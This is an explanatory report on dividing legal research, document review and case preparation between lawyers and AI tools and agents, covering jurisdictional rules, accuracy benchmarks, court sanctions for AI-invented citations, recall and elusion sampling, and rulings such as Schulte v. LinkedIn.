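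### Human steps by jurisdiction

The table lists what each jurisdiction requires or recommends when a firm uses an agent. For New York, it gives the guideline to consult. A dash means the opinion, as described above, has no separate rule for that step. California's binding entries apply from 1 January 2027.

| Step | California | Florida (proposed) | Oregon (advisory, intake only) | New York (advisory) | England and Wales |
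|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgment | **Binding:** no delegating the practice of law. **Advisory:** a lawyer controls strategy | No agents in activities that call for a lawyer's own judgment | – | 1A, competence | **Binding:** an authorised person directs litigation and is responsible for it |
| Advice | **Advisory:** a lawyer supervises and reviews it | Clients know when they are communicating with AI | The firm monitors what the agent tells people | 10A, public-facing systems | **Advisory:** the solicitor is accountable for it |
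| Sending client information out | **Binding:** only into AI systems with restricted access. **Advisory:** safeguards and human review before an agent sends it out | Clients know when an agent is recording | The firm protects confidential information | 6A and 6B, confidentiality | **Advisory:** only into AI systems with appropriate safeguards |
| Dealing with opponents | **Advisory:** a lawyer supervises and reviews it | No depositions or negotiation of claims | – | 9E, systems authorized to act | **Advisory:** no unauthorised person acts as though responsible for the case |
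| Filing | **Binding:** a lawyer verifies citations and tells the court about AI use. **Advisory:** a lawyer approves every document | – | – | 8A, court submissions | **Advisory:** the solicitor is accountable for its accuracy |

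## Dividing the work in legal research

A lawyer has to answer for legal research, but professional rules leave open who does most of it. The job has seven steps. Here they are for the earlier example of a client who wants to enforce a non-compete agreement against a former salesperson:

1. Frame the question. The client may want to stop the salesperson altogether, or only to protect a list of customers.
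2. Choose the jurisdiction and the sources. The agreement may name one state's law while the salesperson works in another.
3. Search for statutes and court decisions.
4. Read them.
5. Check that each one is still good law. A later court may have overruled a decision, or a legislature may have repealed a statute. Lawyers look this up in a citator, a service that lists what later happened to an authority.
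6. Reason from the law to the client's facts.
7. Write the answer.

### Who does each step with four kinds of tool

The table shows who does what if the lawyer accepts the result as is. Products differ, so the entries describe a typical one.

| Step | Keyword search | Chat tool | Tool that answers from a legal database | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | Person | Person | Person | Person, though the agent may split it up |
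| Choose jurisdiction and sources | Person | Tool, unless the prompt names them | Person, often with a filter | Agent, among the sources it can reach |
| Search | Person picks the words, program finds matches | Tool, if it searches at all | Tool | Agent, repeatedly |
| Read | Person | Tool | Tool | Agent |
| Check for good law | Person, with a citator | Often nobody | Depends on the product | Agent, if it has a function for this |
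| Reason | Person | Tool | Tool | Agent |
| Write | Person | Tool | Tool | Agent |

The biggest change is between the first column and the second. A lawyer using a keyword search still reads the law, while a machine reads it in the other three columns. An agent also decides what to look for next and when it has found enough.

The tools also differ in what they can read. A keyword search covers the collection the lawyer opens, such as Westlaw (a subscription service) or CourtListener (a free collection run by a nonprofit). Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that CourtListener lacks some decisions and has no information on whether a case is still good law. ChatGPT searches the open web by default. Products made for lawyers, such as Lexis+ AI, often read only their own databases. An agent may have several sources, and Liu and colleagues gave one both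 web search and CourtListener.

An AI tool sometimes works better when it has access to fewer sources. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a project with public defenders in New Jersey, who first tried a tool that answered legal questions directly and another that searched federal and state case law. Neither was accurate, verifiable and transparent enough. The project settled on a tool that searched the office's past briefs and other materials the defenders already trusted. A defender who finds a good brief still has to read it and check whether the law has changed since a colleague wrote it.

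### How accurate the tools are

The best-known study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, is already dated. It tested products from 2024 that some vendors had promoted as free of invented law. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the products' error rates as 17% to 33%.

*VLAIR* (2025), a newer test by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, compares three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers who could use any source except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers, and Vals AI later dropped one. Lawyers and law librarians scored the responses without knowing who or what had written them. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78–81%, and the lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi.

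These are percentages of the available points, not of correct answers. Each answer could earn up to three points for accuracy, with zero for a wrong or missing answer. A tool that earned three points on 80% of the questions and zero on the rest would score 80%, as would a tool that earned three points on 40% and two points on the others without a single wrong conclusion. The zeros matter more than the average to a firm that may act on the result. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost points because their short answers left out elements of the model answer.

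The test also left out most of the second step. Some of the legal products let users filter by jurisdiction, so each question came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law". Scores were 14 points lower on average on 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions.

Some AI products also misjudged which area of law a question was about. One question asked whether California lets a buyer cancel a deal if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised these as securities terms and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some of them treated the question as one about real estate.

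Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). At least one of the companies tested is also a Vals AI customer. The answers date from July 2025, and the products have probably changed a good deal since.

A harder test produced much worse results. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested survey tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis say can compare the laws of all fifty states in minutes. The test had 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with correct answers taken from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for answering "yes" every time.

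The two products had opposite weaknesses. Westlaw AI found 91% of the laws in the survey, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws, but 69% of its "yes" answers were right. A lawyer would notice a wrong statute sooner than a missing one, because the lawyer can read the wrong one.

Afane and colleagues also tested STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build, and it scored 83%. When they checked its 181 apparent false alarms, 135 turned out to be real provisions that the government's lawyers had missed. With those corrections, STARA's score rose to 92%. The researchers did not recheck all the commercial products' answers in the same way, so those products' scores of 58% and 64% may be somewhat too low. In a sample, though, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false alarms turned out to be correct.

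For agents that plan their own searches, the best evidence is still Drozdov and colleagues' test, in which the top model answered 42.9% of the questions fully. It would be a mistake to conclude that agents are half as good as the products Vals AI tested, because the scores measure different things:

| Tools | Task | What earns credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three legal products and ChatGPT | 199 research questions | Partial points for an incomplete answer | 78–81% of accuracy points |
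| Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI | Yes-or-no questions about state statutes | The right answer, even by luck | 58% and 64% |
| Agent on Claude Opus 4.8 | 413 research questions | Only an answer with every required point | 42.9% |

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) similarly criticizes tests across the field for appearing slowly, measuring different tasks, and capturing particular tools at one moment. A firm that wants an error rate for its own tool could test it on twenty questions its lawyers have already answered. The sample would be small, but it would cover the tool the firm uses and the kind of law it practices.

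### Trials of people working with AI

None of these tests shows what happens when a person does the work with an AI tool. A few randomised trials have studied this, mostly with students.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 59 law students. The students worked much faster with AI, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and unevenly. *AI-Powered Lawyering* later tested newer tools. Students did six tasks with o1-preview (a general reasoning model), with Vincent AI (which draws on legal sources) or without AI. Both tools raised the quality of the work. LawNext (2025), a legal technology news site, reports gains of about 10–28% for o1-preview and 8–15% for Vincent AI, among 127 students.

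In a trial from April 2026, about 100 students at the University of Minnesota synthesised sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. One group used AI at key stages. According to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, revising with AI often helped weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse. A lawyer who is happy with a memo therefore has reason to compare the AI's revision with the original before accepting it.

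The most useful result on the reading step comes from an experiment with 206 law students, summarised in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). When AI highlighted the important passages in a legal complaint, students finished 30% sooner with no measured loss of quality. An AI summary made them neither faster nor better. This may be because careful readers go back to the document to check a summary.

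*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* also reports its own trial, in which people reviewed debt-collection cases where the defendant had never responded. They were faster and more accurate with a purpose-built AI assistant, and this may be the first legal task where AI has been shown to improve both. But the reviewers were checking files, not searching for law. The student trials used models that are now old, so they are a weak guide to how a practising lawyer would do with a current research agent.

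### False citations in court

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings, mostly citations of nonexistent cases. The list had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. A separate UK tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

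People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American entries, and 587 involve lawyers. Vaquill counted 14 lawyer entries for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October. An entry can be just a warning, and only 116 of the 587 record a professional sanction. When courts ordered lawyers to pay, the median amount ordered was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

The list can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. It also doesn't show that the errors come only from chat tools. Most lawyer entries don't identify the tool, but of the 117 that do, about 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

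A lawyer used one of those products in *United States v. Farris* (2026), a case decided by the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. His client, John Farris, had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing the increase in his sentence for leading others. The court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload case documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, which wrote a first draft of the brief. He worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. He did the same for a second brief.

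The judges became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *Washington*, when it had upheld the increase. In *Anthony*, the court had overturned an increase, but over how to count the participants. The brief quoted that decision as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although the defendant had conceded doing so.

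All of these authorities were real, so a paralegal who typed the names into Westlaw would have found them and might have reported that the citations were fine. The lawyer spent his six hours on the last step, writing, and did not properly do the fourth, reading the decisions and comparing them with the draft. Searching each decision for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotations in minutes. The mistake about *Washington* would have taken a little longer to find, because someone would have had to read how the case ended.

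The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It noted that he had been candid and had a clean record over 40 years. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer started again.

The case differs from *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous. The lawyers in *Mata* cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, which they would have discovered if they had tried to open them. When challenged, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

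Even a lawyer who knows about an error may not go back to the source. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that his filing contained invented quotations. In his correction, he removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose an AI tool is 99% reliable on any single citation, and a brief cites 40 authorities. The chance that all 40 citations are right is 0.99 to the 40th power, or about 67%, so the brief has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

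Reading a random sample of citations doesn't help much. If exactly one of the 40 is bad, a lawyer who reads 10 has a 25% chance of finding it, and would have to read 36 to have a 90% chance. Even if the first 10 are good, there is still a 26% chance that the other 30 include an error. Samples can help a firm judge a tool over many briefs, but they can't show that a particular brief has no bad citations, and a lawyer has to verify every citation before it goes to court anyway.

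The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. They may instead cluster, for instance because a tool does badly on an obscure subject. Fewer briefs would then contain errors, but each bad brief would contain more of them, so a sample of its citations would be more likely to include one. If two of the 40 citations are bad, a random sample of 10 will include at least one of them 44% of the time.

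For a chat tool, 1% may be too low an estimate. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted citations that did not exist or whose case name and reference didn't match. The share of these fell from about 25% for early models to 1.23% for a model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations would have a 93% chance of at least one error and would contain between two and three errors on average. Newer models may do better, but the count leaves out real cases that don't support the point they are cited for, which was the problem in *Farris*.

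Another AI tool can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old briefs and had agents look for them. An agent running on GPT-5 found 84% of the errors. If it did equally well on the brief above, the chance of an error going undetected would drop from 33% to about 6%.

But about six in ten of that agent's warnings were false alarms. For Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, the share was about one in four, but it found only 63% of the errors. Real briefs contain fewer errors than the test did, so an even larger share of the warnings would be false. Some false alarms arose because the agents had limited access to case databases. When a genuine case was missing from CourtListener, an agent running on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash often concluded that it was invented. A person with a Westlaw subscription could have checked whether the case existed.

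The GPT-5 agent was good at finding altered quotations (95%), less good at misdescribed decisions (83%) and poor at wrong page numbers (53%). It also found more than ten mistakes that the people who wrote the old briefs had made. It ran out of steps on nearly a third of the excerpts, although the typical excerpt had only two citations. A checker like this seems most useful for deciding what to read first.

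### Errors that the cited sources don't reveal

Opening every source is tedious but dependable for some errors. It does nothing for others:

| Error | Does opening the cited source reveal it? | Human step that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Yes, there is nothing to open | Looking up each citation |
| The quotation is false | Yes | Searching the decision for the words |
| The decision held something else | Only if someone reads it | Reading |
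| The law has changed | Not reliably | Using a citator and checking dates |
| The law is from the wrong place | Only to someone who knows which law governs | Choosing the jurisdiction |
| The answer leaves out an authority | No | A separate search |
| The answer addresses the wrong question | No | Framing the question |

The same applies to facts. The New Mexico Supreme Court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Checking the trial transcript would have caught the invented testimony, but checking the law would not have.

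*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority supports a claim only for a certain place, date, court and stage of a case, so a real citation may still fail to support the claim. For example, Michigan's code still contains a formula for unemployment benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The AI tool STARA cited it as the state's current method. A lawyer who opened the statute would have found the formula and might not have noticed the date.

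Missed authorities are the hardest errors to catch because they don't appear in the answer. A lawyer could open every statute that Lexis+ AI cited in the fifty-state test, discard the wrong ones, and still not know about the 71% of laws it missed. The government's lawyers also missed 135 provisions that STARA found, while STARA missed 69 that were in their survey. A lawyer's own search is therefore worth doing even if the tool's is better.

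The lawyer's own search works best before reading the AI's answer, which would otherwise influence where the lawyer looks. Half an hour with a textbook and a keyword search may be enough to notice that the answer omits a leading case. Asking the AI a narrower question can also help. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

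A sensible division of work with a research agent would leave the start and end of the job to a lawyer. The lawyer first writes down the question, the governing law and the relevant date. This takes a few minutes, and checking the citations later will not fix a mistake made at this stage. The agent can then search, read and draft. Afterwards, a lawyer reads each authority cited in the answer, runs it through a citator and compares the list of authorities with the results of a separate search. For an internal memo on a small point, a lawyer might read only the authorities that the conclusion depends on and mark the others as unread so that nobody later copies them into a brief.

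## Dividing the work in document review

Before a law firm hands its client's documents to the other side in a lawsuit, a person or software has to check whether each one is "responsive" (relevant to a request) and whether it is privileged. A company's emails, chats and files can total hundreds of thousands of documents.

Lawyers don't have to read every document in a collection, although they do have to verify every citation in a brief. In a US federal case, the lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies that it is based on a reasonable inquiry. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that this rule has never required counsel to read everything. Lawyers can therefore leave much of the reading to software, but they need a way to estimate what it missed.

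### From reading everything to running the review

Until the 1990s, teams of lawyers read paper documents in warehouses, sometimes for months, according to *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues. Keyword searches later reduced the number of documents to review, but people still read the ones that matched. Everlaw's *A Sprint to the Finish* suggests 60 documents an hour as a reasonable starting assumption. At that speed, 100,000 documents take about 1,670 hours.

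Classifiers, which spread in the 2010s, are programs that learn from lawyers' decisions. In the early version, people label a set of examples and the program predicts labels for the rest. In continuous active learning (CAL), the program keeps learning as people work and moves the documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. The reviewers stop when they find few relevant documents. Courts and lawyers call these methods technology-assisted review, or TAR.

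A language model can review documents without labelled examples. Because lawyers already write detailed instructions for human reviewers, *Beyond the Bar*, an early study of GPT-4 in a live case, gave the model the same kind of instructions. A current product, Relativity's aiR for Review, returns a recommendation for each document, with reasons and citations to the text. People write the instructions, test them on a sample of documents and check samples of the results.

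An agent can also take over managing the review. It might draft the instructions from the other side's requests, test and revise them, label the collection and prepare the documents for delivery. The table shows a typical division, though a firm can leave more of the work to its own people.

| Step | Reading everything | Classifier | Language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define what is relevant | Person | Person | Person | Agent drafts, person approves |
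| Label examples | Not needed | Person | Person, to test the instructions | Person, to test the agent |
| Decide what is relevant | Person | Person, for documents the classifier puts forward | Model, or a person after the model | Agent |
| Check the discards | Often nobody | Person, from a sample | Person, from a sample | Person, from a sample |
| Decide what is privileged | Person | Person | Person, with the model's suggestions | Person, with the agent's suggestions |
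| Certify the response | Lawyer | Lawyer | Lawyer | Lawyer |

For document review, a step table needs an extra column for the number of documents a person reads at each step. Deciding relevance can mean reading 100,000 documents, while checking the discarded documents may mean reading 1,500. People appear in nearly every row, so counting steps alone would understate how much has changed.

### Precision, recall and elusion

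Suppose a collection has 100,000 documents, of which 10,000 are relevant. An AI tool selects 12,000, and 8,500 of those are relevant. It discards the other 88,000, including 1,500 relevant documents.

- **Precision** is the share of selected documents that are relevant: 8,500 of 12,000, or 71%.
- **Recall** is the share of relevant documents that the tool selected: 8,500 of 10,000, or 85%.
- **Elusion** is the share of discarded documents that are relevant: 1,500 of 88,000, or 1.7%.

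Low precision mostly burdens the firm doing the review, because people have to read irrelevant documents, while low recall mostly harms the other side, which never sees the missing evidence. Selecting more documents usually raises recall but lowers precision, and selecting fewer does the reverse. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either measure, since a tool that discarded the entire collection would classify 90% of it correctly.

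In a real case, nobody knows that there are 10,000 relevant documents. People read the 12,000 that the tool selected and find the 8,500 relevant ones. They then read a random 1,500 of the documents it rejected, for a total of 13,500 documents, or about 225 hours at Everlaw's speed.

If the sample is typical, it contains 26 relevant documents, a rate of 1.7%. The sample may differ a little from the pile by chance, so the usual 95% range for the true rate is about 1.1% to 2.4%. Across 88,000 discards, that is roughly 950 to 2,100 missed documents. Dividing the 8,500 by the sum of the 8,500 and the missed documents gives a recall between about 80% and 90%.

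This range narrows slowly as the sample grows. With 2,400 discards instead of 1,500, recall would be between about 81% and 89%. The calculation also assumes that the people who read the documents label them correctly.

### How people, classifiers and language models compare

The most recent evidence comes from a dispute over one set of 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. The law firm Redgrave published a study of them in June 2026. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence that the company had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

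One review used aiR with written instructions. In the other, a 24-person team read documents in the order a classifier suggested. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result, and found 73 relevant. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website by one of the study's authors, gives these figures:

| | Recall | Precision | Elusion | Human hours |
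|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 29% | 1% | 18 |
| Team with classifier | 64% | 39% | 3% | 1,123 |

The 18 hours don't include reading the documents aiR selected. At a precision of 29%, about seven in ten of those were irrelevant, so few firms would want to hand them over unread. From these figures, aiR would have selected about 10,000 documents from the whole set. Reading them would take another 170 hours or so, which still keeps the total far below 1,123 hours.

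Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and argued that the comparison was unfair, because the classifier's selections counted only if the human team also marked them relevant, while aiR's counted without any human check. When they applied the team's labels to both, aiR's recall fell to 59.5%, slightly below the classifier's 64%. When they counted both tools' selections without a human check, aiR's recall was 88% and the classifier's was 97%.

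That 97% is less impressive than it looks because the classifier had queued 34,409 documents for the team, about three-quarters of the set, and counting all of them as selected would catch nearly everything. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that such a review would probably cost too much. Their stronger evidence is a classifier trained on only 2,000 of the team's labels, which did about as well as aiR. It ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware, after less than an hour of preparation. Cormack and Grossman developed this method, so they have a stake in the result.

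The reanalysis also shows that a human step can lower recall. Adding the team's decisions to aiR's reduced the number of relevant documents delivered by about a third, as judged by the expert. But the expert's labels are only one lawyer's reading. Cormack and Grossman measure the overlap between two reviewers by dividing the number of documents both marked relevant by the number that at least one did. If two people each mark 100 documents and agree on 50, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or 0.33. The expert's overlap was 0.32 with the team, 0.42 with a strict reading of aiR's labels, and 0.28 with the liberal reading that aiR needed to reach 88% recall.

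Earlier studies found similar disagreement. Cormack and Grossman cite overlaps of 0.16 to 0.35 between professional reviewers, and 0.60 to 0.81 for one expert who labelled the same documents twice. A recall figure therefore partly measures how closely a tool's selections match the judgment of whoever labelled the test sample.

Keeling and colleagues also tested aiR on 1,600 documents from a client's past case. Its recall was 89% and its precision 85%, measured against human reviewers' labels. The tool was less consistent at sorting documents by legal issue, and its accuracy often depended on the nuances of the issue.

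Most of the evidence on agents comes from their vendors. ChannelBiz's *Syllo and Elite Litigation Practitioners Reveal How Agentic AI Document Review Is Transforming Complex Litigation*, a press release, reports that a law firm used Syllo's agentic system on 100,000 documents, with an estimated recall of 99.4% and precision of 95.56%. Experts often disagree with one another, so a buyer should ask who labelled the test sample and whether the labellers could see the system's answers.

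Older studies had already cast doubt on whether reading everything is the safest method. The *Agentic Document Review White Paper* (2025) puts average recall for human reviewers at roughly 60%. In 2009 tests cited by Cormack and Grossman, technology-assisted review of 569,034 emails achieved recall of 69% to 87% and precision of 67% to 88%, even though relevant emails were rare.

Price may matter more than these differences. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 23 respondents gave prices for both AI review and on-site review by lawyers, and 18 of them put AI review in a lower price band per document. None of the comparisons shows which method would work best on another firm's documents, so a firm has to measure recall in each case.

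### How courts came to accept machine review

In 2012 Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first judicial opinion approving technology-assisted review, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he called it "black letter law" that courts will permit the method if the party handing over documents wants to use it. In England, the rules of the Business and Property Courts require parties to consider such technology for collections of more than 50,000 documents, according to PLC Magazine (2026).

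Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) noted that no authority had yet declared it reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents are relevant. In December 2025, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor forbade AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal did not consider the technology experimental or generally inappropriate, as long as it assists human review under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

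*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in California on 30 June 2026, went further. DLA Piper (2026), the law firm where Peck now works, describes it as the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final relevance decisions. LinkedIn used 25 searches to narrow the collection to 204,444 documents, then had aiR decide which were relevant. People checked only samples from each category.

The plaintiffs asked the court to ban the keyword filtering, order LinkedIn to run aiR on all 19 custodians' complete files, and order LinkedIn to disclose its error rates. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests. The parties' agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using technology-assisted review, and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific gap in what they received. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler,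 2026) stresses that the judge gave the tool no special scrutiny.

The ruling is narrower than some of the commentary implies. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues note in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (2026) that the plaintiffs never contested aiR's role as final decision-maker, so the judge did not have to rule on it. The order also doesn't bind other courts. It makes it hard for the plaintiffs to find out how much aiR missed, because only LinkedIn has the discarded documents.

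### What the other side may see

Two days after *Schulte*, another judge in the same district gave the requesting party more in *FTC v. Uber*. Uber's reviewers had marked only about 10% of documents relevant, so the Federal Trade Commission suspected that they were training their classifier with too narrow an idea of relevance. Uber attributed the low rate to broad search terms. The judge ordered Uber to hand over 300 random documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). If the FTC found no mistakes among the 300, the error rate across all the documents marked as not relevant would probably be below 1%.

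The FTC also wanted Uber to raise its recall target from 75% to 85%. The judge refused because only 11 days remained before the deadline. HaystackID's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes an order in a different case, a year earlier, that let Uber audit how the plaintiffs' lawyers had judged the relevance of social media posts.

Parties can also agree to much more than a court would order. In *James v. Cerebras*, authors are suing an AI company that they accuse of training models on pirated books. In July 2026 the judge approved the two sides' agreement on how to review documents with AI. Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, and eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) set out its main terms:

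- A person confirms the AI's privilege decisions.
- The other side receives the instructions given to the AI, and any change to them within three business days. A party can hold back a proprietary instruction, but has to let the other side's lawyers inspect it.
- People read a random sample of the discards, large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence.
- If more than 3% of the discards turn out to be relevant, the parties confer and correct the process.
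- People check for invented content and misclassified documents.

The usual formula gives a sample of about 2,400 documents, roughly six times as many as the more common 5-point margin would need. Twigger, a discovery lawyer, would not have agreed to these terms. The federal rules don't require any of them, and courts have generally treated a recall of 70–80% as defensible.

The 3% limit may be less strict than it sounds, because elusion depends on how rare relevant documents are. In the worked example, 3% of the discards would be 2,640 missed documents and a recall of 76%. If the collection held only 1,000 relevant documents, a tool that discarded all 100,000 would have an elusion rate of 1%. The Redgrave team's review missed more than a third of the relevant documents, yet its elusion rate works out at just under 3%. Because a low elusion rate can hide poor recall, the Cerebras agreement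 also requires the parties to report recall and precision.

Courts have not settled whether they can force a firm to reveal its instructions. Berman and colleagues compare them to the written guidance for human reviewers, which is generally protected as lawyers' work. Expert witnesses may have less protection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling that an expert's opinions were based in part on the prompts her team used to pick documents for her. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. A firm would do well to save every version of its instructions, its samples and their results, even if it never expects to share them.

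### Why people keep the privilege decisions

If the tool misses a relevant document, the firm can still hand it over a week later. A privileged document is hard to take back once the firm has handed it over, because the other side may already have read it. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019) adds that the firm risks losing the document's legal protection.

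A court order can remove part of that risk. Under the Cerebras agreement, handing over a privileged document doesn't waive the privilege in that case or any other. But the opponent's lawyers would still know anything they had read in the document, such as the client's settlement strategy.

Privilege is also harder to judge from the text alone, because it depends on who was in a conversation and why. Suppose a company's general counsel emails, "Hold off on the Ohio shipment." That could be legal advice or an ordinary business decision. If the email also went to an outsider, it may not have been confidential. Someone who knows the company may be able to tell, or can ask the client, while a tool may have only names and addresses.

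*An Empirical Study on Transfer Learning for Privilege Review* (2021) describes a method by Oard and colleagues that weighs the cost of human review against the cost of mistakes. Decisions about relevance and privilege need different treatment because mistakes in them can differ greatly in cost. As an invented example, suppose a lawyer's review of one document costs $2 and is always correct. If missing a relevant document costs $40 on average, review is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 5%. If disclosing a privileged document costs $10,000, review is worthwhile when the chance is above one in 5,000.

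In the worked example, people read all 12,000 selected documents before anything leaves the firm, so they can decide on privilege at the same time. If the tool made the final relevance decisions, as in *Schulte*, the firm would need a separate privilege check. It might search the 12,000 for lawyers' names and have a lawyer read the 900 that match. A random sample would be a weak safeguard for the other 11,100. If five of them were privileged, a sample of 1,500 would miss all five about half the time.

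*Schulte* did not deal with privilege review, and ComplexDiscovery sees nothing in the order to suggest that this review is unnecessary when a machine decides relevance. In a practical arrangement, the tool flags possible privilege as widely as it can, and a lawyer decides on every flagged document. The tool should not be able to clear a flag by itself.

### Mistakes that good numbers can hide

Vague instructions cause errors that look consistent. If the Redgrave instructions had specified "documents about opioid marketing", aiR might have selected thousands of routine sales emails. Human reviewers with the same instructions would probably have disagreed or asked questions, which would have alerted a supervisor, whereas a model may apply one wrong reading to the entire collection. Before running the model, a firm can have two lawyers label the same hundred documents from the draft instructions.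 Where their labels differ, the wording may need work. The final test needs new documents because the team has already adjusted the instructions to fit the first hundred.

Sampling the wrong set of documents can make a poor review look perfect. The Redgrave team followed a standard method by sampling the pile of documents it had set aside. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that this check put recall at 100%, when the true figure was 64%. Most of the missing documents were not in that pile. An expert's sample contained 26 missed documents, and Cormack and Grossman's figures imply that the classifier had shown about 24 of them to the reviewers, who marked them as not relevant. The classifier also trained on those incorrect labels.

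The same thing could happen in the worked example. Suppose the people who read the 12,000 selected documents wrongly reject one in five of the relevant ones, so the firm hands over 6,800 instead of 8,500. True recall is then 68%. But the sample of 1,500 comes only from the tool's discards, so the firm would estimate recall at about 82%. The firm also needs either a random sample of the whole collection or a second person to sample the documents the reviewers rejected. The FTC's 300 documents came from a set of reviewer-rejected documents.

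Reviewers who copy the tool's labels also make the tool look better than it is. In the worked example, the sample of discards contains 26 relevant documents. If reviewers can see that the tool marked each one "not relevant" and accept that label for half of them, they find only 13, and the estimate of recall rises from 85% to 92%.

The Redgrave study offers a mild example of this influence. After the blind test, the expert used aiR's reasons to reconsider 151 documents that aiR had selected and he had rejected. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Keeling thinks the tool helped the expert find what he had missed, and notes that the expert usually kept his original label. Cameron objects that no second expert checked whether the reasons were correct or merely persuasive, and that nobody tested whether aiR's reasons could also change the expert's mind about documents he had marked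 relevant.

Both uses can fit into one review if they happen in the right order. Reviewers label the test sample without seeing the tool's answers, and the firm calculates recall from those labels. The reviewers read the tool's reasons only after that, for the documents where they disagree with the tool, and a second lawyer decides any proposed label changes.

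## Dividing the work in case preparation

An agent that prepares a case has to read a client's private records and also write to opponents and courts. Legal research is mostly reading, and in document review a firm can wait until the review is finished before sending anything out. In a claim for an unpaid invoice, however, the first letter may go out within days, based on whatever the agent has read by then.

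The work has eight parts, some of which repeat as the case goes on:

1. Intake, which means finding out what happened and whether there is a claim.
2. Collecting the contract, invoices, messages and other records.
3. Building a chronology, a dated list of events with the record that supports each one.
4. Finding gaps in the evidence, such as a delivery that nobody signed for.
5. Drafting the claim and the responses that tell the other side what evidence exists (called discovery in the US and disclosure in England).
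6. Dealing with the client and the opponent, including any offer to settle.
7. Filing papers with the court.
8. Preparing for the hearing, which includes witness statements and the bundle, a set of documents that everyone in court uses.

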